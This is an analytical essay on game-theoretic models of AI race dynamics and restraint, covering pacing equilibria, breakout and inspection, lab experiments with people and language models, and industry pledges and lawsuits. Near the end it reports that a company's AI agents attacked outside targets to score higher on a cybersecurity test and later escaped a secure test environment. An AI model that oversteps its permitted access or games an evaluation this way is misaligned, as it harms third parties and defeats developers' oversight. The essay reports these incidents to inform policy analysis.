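Between states, the loser of a race to AGI might keep some power to punish the winner. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and disable its nuclear weapons with swarms of tiny drones. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, gives reasons to doubt this. A country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed even a few dozen warheads would invite retaliation. The threat of retaliation would limit what a winner could take from the loser. But a threat of nuclear war over a rival's AGI programme would hardly be credible.

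### RAND's repeated race

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot model to a race of uncertain length. In each round, two countries choose whether to hold back or race. With probability p, no AGI arrives, and they collect a return from ordinary AI and choose again. Otherwise, AGI arrives and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game. The return from ordinary AI is C for each country if both hold back and D for each if both race. If only one races, it gets F and its rival gets E.

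If each country must keep the same pace until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when:

(first-mover gain − c) × (1 − p)/p < C − F

If the first-mover gain is 1.6, as before, and the harm from racing, c, is 1, holding back has to earn 0.07 more per round than racing alone when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 0.6 more when the chance is 50%.

A grim trigger changes the condition to:

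c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p) × first-mover gain + p(F − D)

The left side is what a developer loses by cheating and turning the rest of the race into a joint race, and the right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival responds. If the interim returns are all equal, c only has to exceed (1 − p) times the first-mover gain, whereas in the one-shot game it had to exceed the whole gain. A harm of 1 is now enough to deter cheating if AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the rival responds, and a harm of 0.1 is enough if that chance is below 6.25%.

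A round is effectively the time a country needs to notice cheating and react, so faster detection makes restraint easier. A low chance of AGI in each round has a second effect, which can make restraint easier or harder. The table shows how much a country gains by keeping the agreement when c is 1 and F equals D.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Joint restraint earns 0.1 more per round | The same | 0.1 less |
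|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| **40%** | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| **10%** | 1.74 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| **5%** | 2.82 | 0.92 | −0.98 |

When AGI is far away, the interim returns matter most. Abraham and colleagues emphasise the hopeful case, in which C is greater than D and a long race makes cooperation stable. But if customers pay more for faster progress, a developer that holds back over a long wait loses too much revenue. In the right-hand column, an agreement is possible only when AGI is neither very close nor very distant.

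The model also assumes that the chance of AGI is constant, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Suppose the interim returns are equal and both countries know that this chance will eventually rise above 62.5% and stay there. They will race from then on anyway, so threatening to do so deters neither country, and the agreement unravels backwards from that date.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

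In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximizing firms that at every moment choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the institutions that manage AI, rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, which can grow with the distance above the threshold. The hazard continues during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

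Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The firms hold back by "pacing", which means that both advance at speed g, exactly along the threshold, so they keep growing and run no risk.

If both firms move from speed g to full speed, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one firm does so, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because its rival hasn't sped up. The result depends on how these two gains compare with λ, the "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual risks.

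| Effective hazard (λ) | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| **From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α** | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Above 1 | Only pacing |

This result, Theorem 1, concerns strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold, and that are a firm's best choice from every position. "Only pacing" means that racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. Below the lower cutoff, if firms also discount future profits heavily enough, two firms that both start at the threshold will race forever, even if their strategies can depend on everything that has happened.

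The benefit of being able to respond is clearest beside a game in which each firm must choose pacing or racing once and keep to it. These are one firm's payoffs for the same α, β and g, with a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 3:

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game if the choice is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock |
| **0.9** | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
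| **1.2** | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt |

At a hazard of 0.9, firms that can't change their choices face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. If they can watch each other and respond at once, a firm that speeds up can't keep the payoff of 0.42 from racing alone. If its rival races in return, it gets only 0.34, less than the 0.40 it gets when both pace. A greater hazard therefore favours restraint, whereas a larger catastrophe in Tan's model does not.

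The cutoffs can still be alarmingly high, and firms will knowingly accept more danger the faster the market grows. Suppose α is twice β and safety advances at half the racing speed. If two racing firms' profits would grow by 10% a year, pacing becomes possible at about a 5% yearly chance of disaster, and racing stops being an equilibrium at about 9%. If their profits would double every year, the figures are 29% and 50%.

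### How the threat of a race sustains pacing

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind races to catch up. The leader waits for the other firm, sometimes after racing a little further, as long as safety isn't too far behind. When the two firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then pace along it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up.

If they are too far above it, both race forever, because waiting would cost too much. With the figures in the table and a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms will wait only about 0.12 units of time, a period in which racing would have raised their profits by about 13%. So even firms that would keep an agreement may refuse to start one late.

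One firm also cannot bring about the better equilibrium just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows to the safe pace until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader therefore races, although both firms would prefer that they both keep to the safe pace permanently.

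A grim trigger can also sustain pacing. Both firms pace, and if either departs from the safe path, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a wider range of profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing is then possible exactly when, at every point along the path, each firm prefers pacing forever to racing forever. The threat is believable because once one firm is racing, the other does best to race too.

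Faster safety progress helps sustain restraint because firms give up less by keeping to the safe pace. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. Patience also helps if the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to dangers late in the race. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

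Cooperation between firms is not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are patient enough and the hazard is moderate, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold. Each firm accepts the risk from the other's turn in return for its own turn, and both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing. A regulator who sees two firms cooperating therefore can't assume that they are avoiding danger.

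### The longest delay that pacing can survive

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, the model is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly races can now build a lead of (1 − g)d before its rival responds, where d is the lag in the response. Under a grim trigger, the rival then races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are at top speed. The firm that cheated keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game.

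When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In between, if the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, there is a longest lag at which cheating is just not worthwhile. With the same figures as before and a constant hazard, their formula gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time | In months, if racing firms' profits would double in a year |
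|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 | 6 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 | 10.5 |

Firms could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organization METR, work inside the companies. An evaluator who reports after one month instead of eight could make an agreement possible at a hazard of 0.8.

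The results depend on some strong assumptions:

- There are only two firms. A third that ignored the agreement could push the frontier past the threshold by itself.
- Each firm can see its rival's capability, at once or after a known lag. In reality, developers have to infer it from tests and leaks, and may mistake a good product for a breach.
- Nobody controls safety progress. A firm can't hire more safety researchers or neglect the ones it has, and everyone knows where the threshold is. Two real companies might each think that they were pacing and that the other was racing.
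- There is no finish line. A lead raises a firm's profits, but it never wins the whole market or gains the power to stop its rival.

Because of the last assumption, the model fits competition over steadily improving AI better than it fits a race that ends when someone builds AGI. In such a race, a firm with a secret lead could finish before its rival has a chance to respond.

### Is breakout too easy?

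Aschenbrenner thinks any AI arms control treaty would be extremely unstable in a tight race. He argues that a country could break out of it, race through an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and gain a decisive advantage. Each country would also fear that the other was about to do so.

The objection concerns three quantities: the value of a successful breakout, the time it takes and the time the other side needs to detect it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models all three together. In its model, two countries, one six months ahead, agree to pause. Without monitoring, they face a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. If one country secretly advances and the other finds out in time, the second restarts its own programme and both get P.

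Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here it is 32%. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader, so monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a secret programme is enough to deter it. Monitoring this slow works only because a breakout isn't worth much more than cooperation. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be worth far more. Gan's formula gives these averages for larger prizes and faster breakouts:

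| Value of a successful breakout (T) | Chance of detection needed | Average time to detection if a breakout takes 12 months | If it takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 31 months | 5 months |
| 25 | 94% | 4 months | 3 weeks |

Each country must also think the monitoring is worth its cost. Gan chose a cost for illustration, at which neither country would pay for an average detection time below 18 months, so only the top-left case would work, but nobody knows the real cost. Aschenbrenner's conclusion is right if breakout is quick and valuable and inspection is expensive, but he doesn't show that inspection must be too slow.

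Growth in computing power makes the agreement harder to sustain. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, although neither country's AI has improved. In the main example, the agreement fails after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to equal safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months. But if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

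In this model, a country that cheats despite the deterrent of a 32% detection rate still succeeds 68% of the time. Inspectors would have to find a secret programme within about five months on average to hold that figure to 10% at the start of the pause, which is far faster than either country would pay for.

The threat to restart must also be believable. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would rather keep waiting than restart if its rival broke the pause, so the threat doesn't deter the rival. After about six months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat believable. On these figures, the agreement holds only between about month 6 and month 10.

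*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the opposite problem, in which a firm that really has stopped must wait for its rival to find out. Stopping is permanent in this model. In one example, each firm's payoff is 10 if both stop at once and about 1.2 if both race forever. A firm should stop first if the news would take 15 units of time or less, on average, to reach its rival. At an average of 15, the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before a disaster. If news travels more slowly than that, racing forever is an equilibrium.

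When firms hardly trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational and would ever stop. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two rational firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, the news arrives soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

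### What inspectors would have to see

If one side breaches the agreement, the other has to detect the breach, decide that it matters and restart its own work before the violator gains a decisive lead. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement's life from 19 months to 11. Evidence that appears only when a rival releases a product may come far too late.

Gan borrows an inspection system proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, all training would take place in audited facilities, and researchers would work openly. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the system might well detect a secret training run that needed a great many chips.

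A breakout might not need a large training run. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal a finished American model and use it to automate its own AI research. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what chips were being used for as well as where they were. They would also need access to internal models and a way to tell safety research from capability research. Even then, they might miss advances in algorithms, which Aschenbrenner credits with at least half of AI progress, because a new algorithm may involve nothing they can count.

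## How experimental players and AI companies have behaved

The evidence about how people behave in a race to AGI comes from small games played for money and from what AI companies have promised and done so far, because no such race has finished yet.

### A race for a few pounds

In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had people play a simplified race between two technology companies. The game comes from a model that The Anh Han and three co-authors published in *To regulate or not* (2020).

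In Han's model, a safe team works slowly and pays for its precautions. An unsafe team works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. The first team to finish wins a prize. If the prize is much larger than what the teams earn along the way, two unsafe teams earn more per round than two safe ones whenever s(1 − p) is above 1. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this is true for any setback risk below 33%.

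Safe teams have the advantage only when an unsafe team's risk of a setback is above 78%. A safe team gets half the prize on average against another safe team, and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team that avoids a setback gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against an unsafe one, and gets it sooner. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, every team would do better if all were safe, but teams that copy whoever is doing well tend to become unsafe.

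In each round of the experiment, two participants choose at the same time between safe work, which moves their company forward 1 step, and unsafe work, which moves it 1.5 steps. The companies share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and a safe company pays 1 for its precautions. These are the deadlock payoffs described earlier, where unsafe work always earns more in the current round. The race lasts at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth onwards has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds.

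The company that is ahead at the end wins 100, or each company gets 50 if they tie. A company that wins or ties can then suffer a setback, in which case it loses everything it earned in the race. The probability of a setback is a maximum set by the experimenters, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe work.

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The prize of 100 was worth £2. They first compared maximum risks of 60% and 90%, expecting people to be more careful at 90%, and added a 10% group after seeing the results. These are the shares of unsafe choices from the second round onwards:

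| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 97 | 64% |
| **60%** | 105 | 56% |
| **90%** | 136 | 56% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. The researchers also measured people's willingness to take risks beforehand, using a choice of gambles, but it did not predict how they played.

### What players who never change strategy would do

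These results can be compared with those of two players who each choose safe or unsafe work once and keep to it. Two safe players expect 59 each over the whole race, and two unsafe players expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. If one player is unsafe and the other safe, the unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − p) and the safe player gets 5.4.

Joint safety is therefore an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which means a maximum risk of about 51.5% or more. Joint unsafe work is an equilibrium when 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which means a risk of up to about 92.1%. Below 51.5% only unsafe play is stable, above 92.1% only safe play is, and in between both are. For the three groups in the experiment, the payoffs are:

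| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| **60%** | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| **90%** | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

By this benchmark, a prisoner's dilemma needs a maximum risk between about 13% and 51.5%, so none of the groups played one. The required trust is 68% at a maximum risk of 60%, but only 3% at 90%. If people had reasoned this way, almost everyone in the 90% group should have played safe.

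Players had a good reason to choose unsafe work some of the time, because they could change their choice every round. If a rival always plays safe in a nine-round race, a player who chooses unsafe work just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. The risk of a setback is only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Playing this way is worth about 99, compared with 59 for always playing safe. Some unsafe play therefore makes sense in every group, but this reasoning justifies only one unsafe round in nine, and people chose five.

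### Copying the rival

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a participant chose unsafe work were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe move rather than a safe one. People often copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas too. In the two-firm pacing model, the threat that the rival will copy an unsafe move holds both companies back, but the same habit can keep a race going once someone has started it.

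The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe work, a player's odds of choosing unsafe work were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and lost significance when the researchers left participants' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among people who had just chosen unsafe work against a safe rival, those with a bigger lead had slightly higher odds of choosing unsafe work again. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

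### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves, in a study from August 2026. These are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds, with people for comparison:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
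| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 73% |
| **Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite** | Between 73% and 83% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but people differed from one another far more than runs of most models did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

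Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk much more sharply than people did. It chose unsafe work almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It chose unsafe work 33% of the time on average, which implies that it mostly played safe at 60% too. These choices give two identical players the highest payoff at each risk level. But a model playing against a copy of itself is in much the same position as the two like-minded people in Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, so its caution doesn't show how it would treat a stranger.

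A theoretical model of players who imitate successful strategies predicts 99% unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People's behaviour hardly resembles these predictions, and the July study could match the human figures only by assuming that players often choose at random.

Telling a language model that it represented a very risk-tolerant executive, instead of a very cautious one, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own risk tolerance had almost no effect on how often they made unsafe choices. If companies ever let AI agents make such decisions, the wording of the instructions could matter more than which model they use.

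It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. A low rate of unsafe play might therefore reflect miscalculation rather than caution.

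In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These results give little support to the idea that each extra rival makes unsafe work more likely, but the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding rivals.

### When only the reckless player suffers

In both studies, a setback ruins only a company that took the risk and then won or tied. A reckless rival can therefore hurt a safe player only by winning, whereas an AGI catastrophe would harm both.

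Suppose that one setback, with the same probability, wiped out both companies' earnings. A safe player facing an unsafe one would then expect 5.4(1 − p) instead of 5.4, less than the 68(1 − p) it would expect from also playing unsafe. Unsafe play by both would be an equilibrium at any risk below 100%, because playing safe would no longer protect a company from a setback caused by its rival. The upper cutoff of 92.1% would disappear, while the 51.5% risk needed for joint safety would stay the same. Tan describes this effect, in which a shared loss cancels out once a player expects its rival to go ahead.

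The experiments are therefore useful evidence about how people respond to a fast rival when being careful means losing a prize. They can't show whether people would take the same risks if a mistake would also ruin the rival or kill bystanders. People might be more careful because they don't want to hurt anyone else, or less careful because they think they are doomed anyway. Unlike companies, the participants also couldn't talk to each other or make agreements.

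### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' behaviour is harder to interpret, because nobody knows their payoffs. Telling a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt would require seeing what a company does when it is sure its rivals are holding back, and no company has been in that position. A company that refuses to slow down alone could be playing either game. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but could equally have called it a stag hunt.

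In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that this might typically apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This promise fits neither game, because OpenAI would hold back while its rival carried on. The promise makes sense if OpenAI cares much more about AGI being safe than about who builds it, so that L is almost as high as W. It may also have helped to recruit idealistic researchers, and OpenAI gave up little by making it when AGI seemed far away. OpenAI decides for itself which projects count as safety-conscious and how close they are to AGI.

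That discretion now matters because the media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as currently winning the race, yet OpenAI has kept competing with it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI believes that Anthropic isn't close enough to AGI, believes that it isn't careful enough, or no longer intends to keep the promise.

Later commitments depend more openly on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its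 models.

Some companies also say they would show restraint if others did. A Lawfare article quotes one market-leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

A company's promise to match its rivals fits a stag hunt, since in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would race even if everyone else stopped. The promise also fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it might be part of a threat to retaliate. The company might also want an excuse to lower its standards later, or credit for a pause it never expects to have to make. If every company promises only to match the others, none has committed to pausing first.

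### The call to pace the frontier

By September 2026, the companies were under pressure to do more. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other outside targets while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a few days before Amodei's call, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

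On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei said pacing didn't mean stopping training, and that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

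Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

One would expect these statements in a stag hunt, where each company prefers joint restraint but needs to know that the others will join in. They are weak evidence, though, because a company that meant to race would also want its rivals to slow down. In the RAND example with c = 3, a developer that races gets 4.6 if its rival holds back and only 3 if the rival races too. Even a developer that planned to race would therefore publicly agree to restraint, since doing so gives up nothing and might persuade its rival to hold back.

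David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a similar point more bluntly by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, they were either seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies, or staging an election-season stunt.

The charge that pacing protects the leading companies has some merit. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and he doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. If W = 10 and L = 2, a leader that would win 90% of the time at an equal pace expects a prize of 9.2, while its rival expects 2.8. An agreement that preserves that order is therefore worth a great deal to the leader, even if it makes nobody safer.

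This doesn't explain why companies that were behind agreed. They might have hoped that the leader would slow down more than they did, or that rules would keep out newcomers. Berkowitz suggests that all the companies may have wanted to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on the most advanced AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a simpler commercial motive, that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. If slower development is also more profitable, the companies are closer to playing a harmony game than a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and they don't need much of an agreement.

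The danger could be real whatever the companies' motives, since a company can benefit from a safety rule that the world also needs. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would restrict the leading company as much as everyone else.

### What has happened since

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

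Audits could make restraint easier later by showing each company what the others are doing, which would help it reach the required trust. But a company can accept an audit without slowing down, so it might sign the accord whether it faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, or simply for public relations.

In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The company took on this burden without waiting for its rivals, though it is a small burden compared with slowing down. He also called for a law that would require such evaluators and limit the speed of AI development, including limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thinks stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

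This makes the proposal more like a solution to a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt with a few companies that trust each other, talking might be enough. A law with penalties is useful when companies would cheat even on partners they trusted, or when there are too many companies for trust to work. Amodei had already accepted in September that pacing could go no further than the American lead over Chinese projects allowed, so China is in the position of the third developer that can undo an agreement between two others.

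### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Six days after the September statements, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees as evidence of coordination.

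The subscribers object to private agreements between rivals. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

They object to the slowdown as if it were a cartel. Two shops that secretly agree to raise prices are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by undercutting the other. Customers benefit when one of them does, so antitrust law aims to keep such shops from cooperating. The comparison fails if the AI race could end in catastrophe, because then the customers also suffer when the agreement breaks down. Whether a slowdown harms or helps them depends on how much danger it removes, which is uncertain and also determines which game the companies are playing.

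If the subscribers are right, the law lets a company hold back alone and risk getting S, but doesn't let it agree with its rivals that they will all hold back and get R. This would be a serious obstacle even in a stag hunt, where companies need to assure one another that they will hold back. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) had warned that fear of antitrust action might also discourage companies from testing models together or sharing safety information.

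Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the government to mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both could be right, because a company can publish a safety method or delay its own model without anyone's permission, but a joint limit on speed is much closer to what antitrust law normally forbids.

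A less drastic option is official guidance. Another Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

Guidance of this kind might be enough for joint research, but it might not protect an agreement to pause, and companies would still face private lawsuits. A broad exemption, on the other hand, could let the leading companies use talks about safety to divide up customers or keep out smaller rivals. The dispute doesn't show which game the companies are playing, because a company has good reason to ask for a waiver whether it sincerely wants to cooperate, wants a cartel, or wants an excuse to do nothing until the waiver arrives.

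### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI has twice paused training without any agreement to do so, once before the September statements and once after. Axios reported Altman as saying that the Hugging Face attack in July forced the company to pause training its own models. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment.

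In a one-off prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a company that expects its rivals to keep going should keep going too. OpenAI held back anyway, so its payoffs for these decisions look more like those of a harmony game. The most likely reason is that much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself. If a model breaks into other companies' computers, its developer can lose customers and face lawsuits and action from regulators, as a carmaker can when it sells a faulty car. The laboratory game is similar, because a setback there ruins the company that took the risk.

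OpenAI may also have paused the second time to show that Altman's support for pacing two weeks earlier was sincere, or to answer people like Sacks. Either way, a pause in training is better evidence than a promise, because the company loses time by pausing. But a company that will stop to deal with a security failure might still refuse to give up a lead of several months when it thinks AGI is close.
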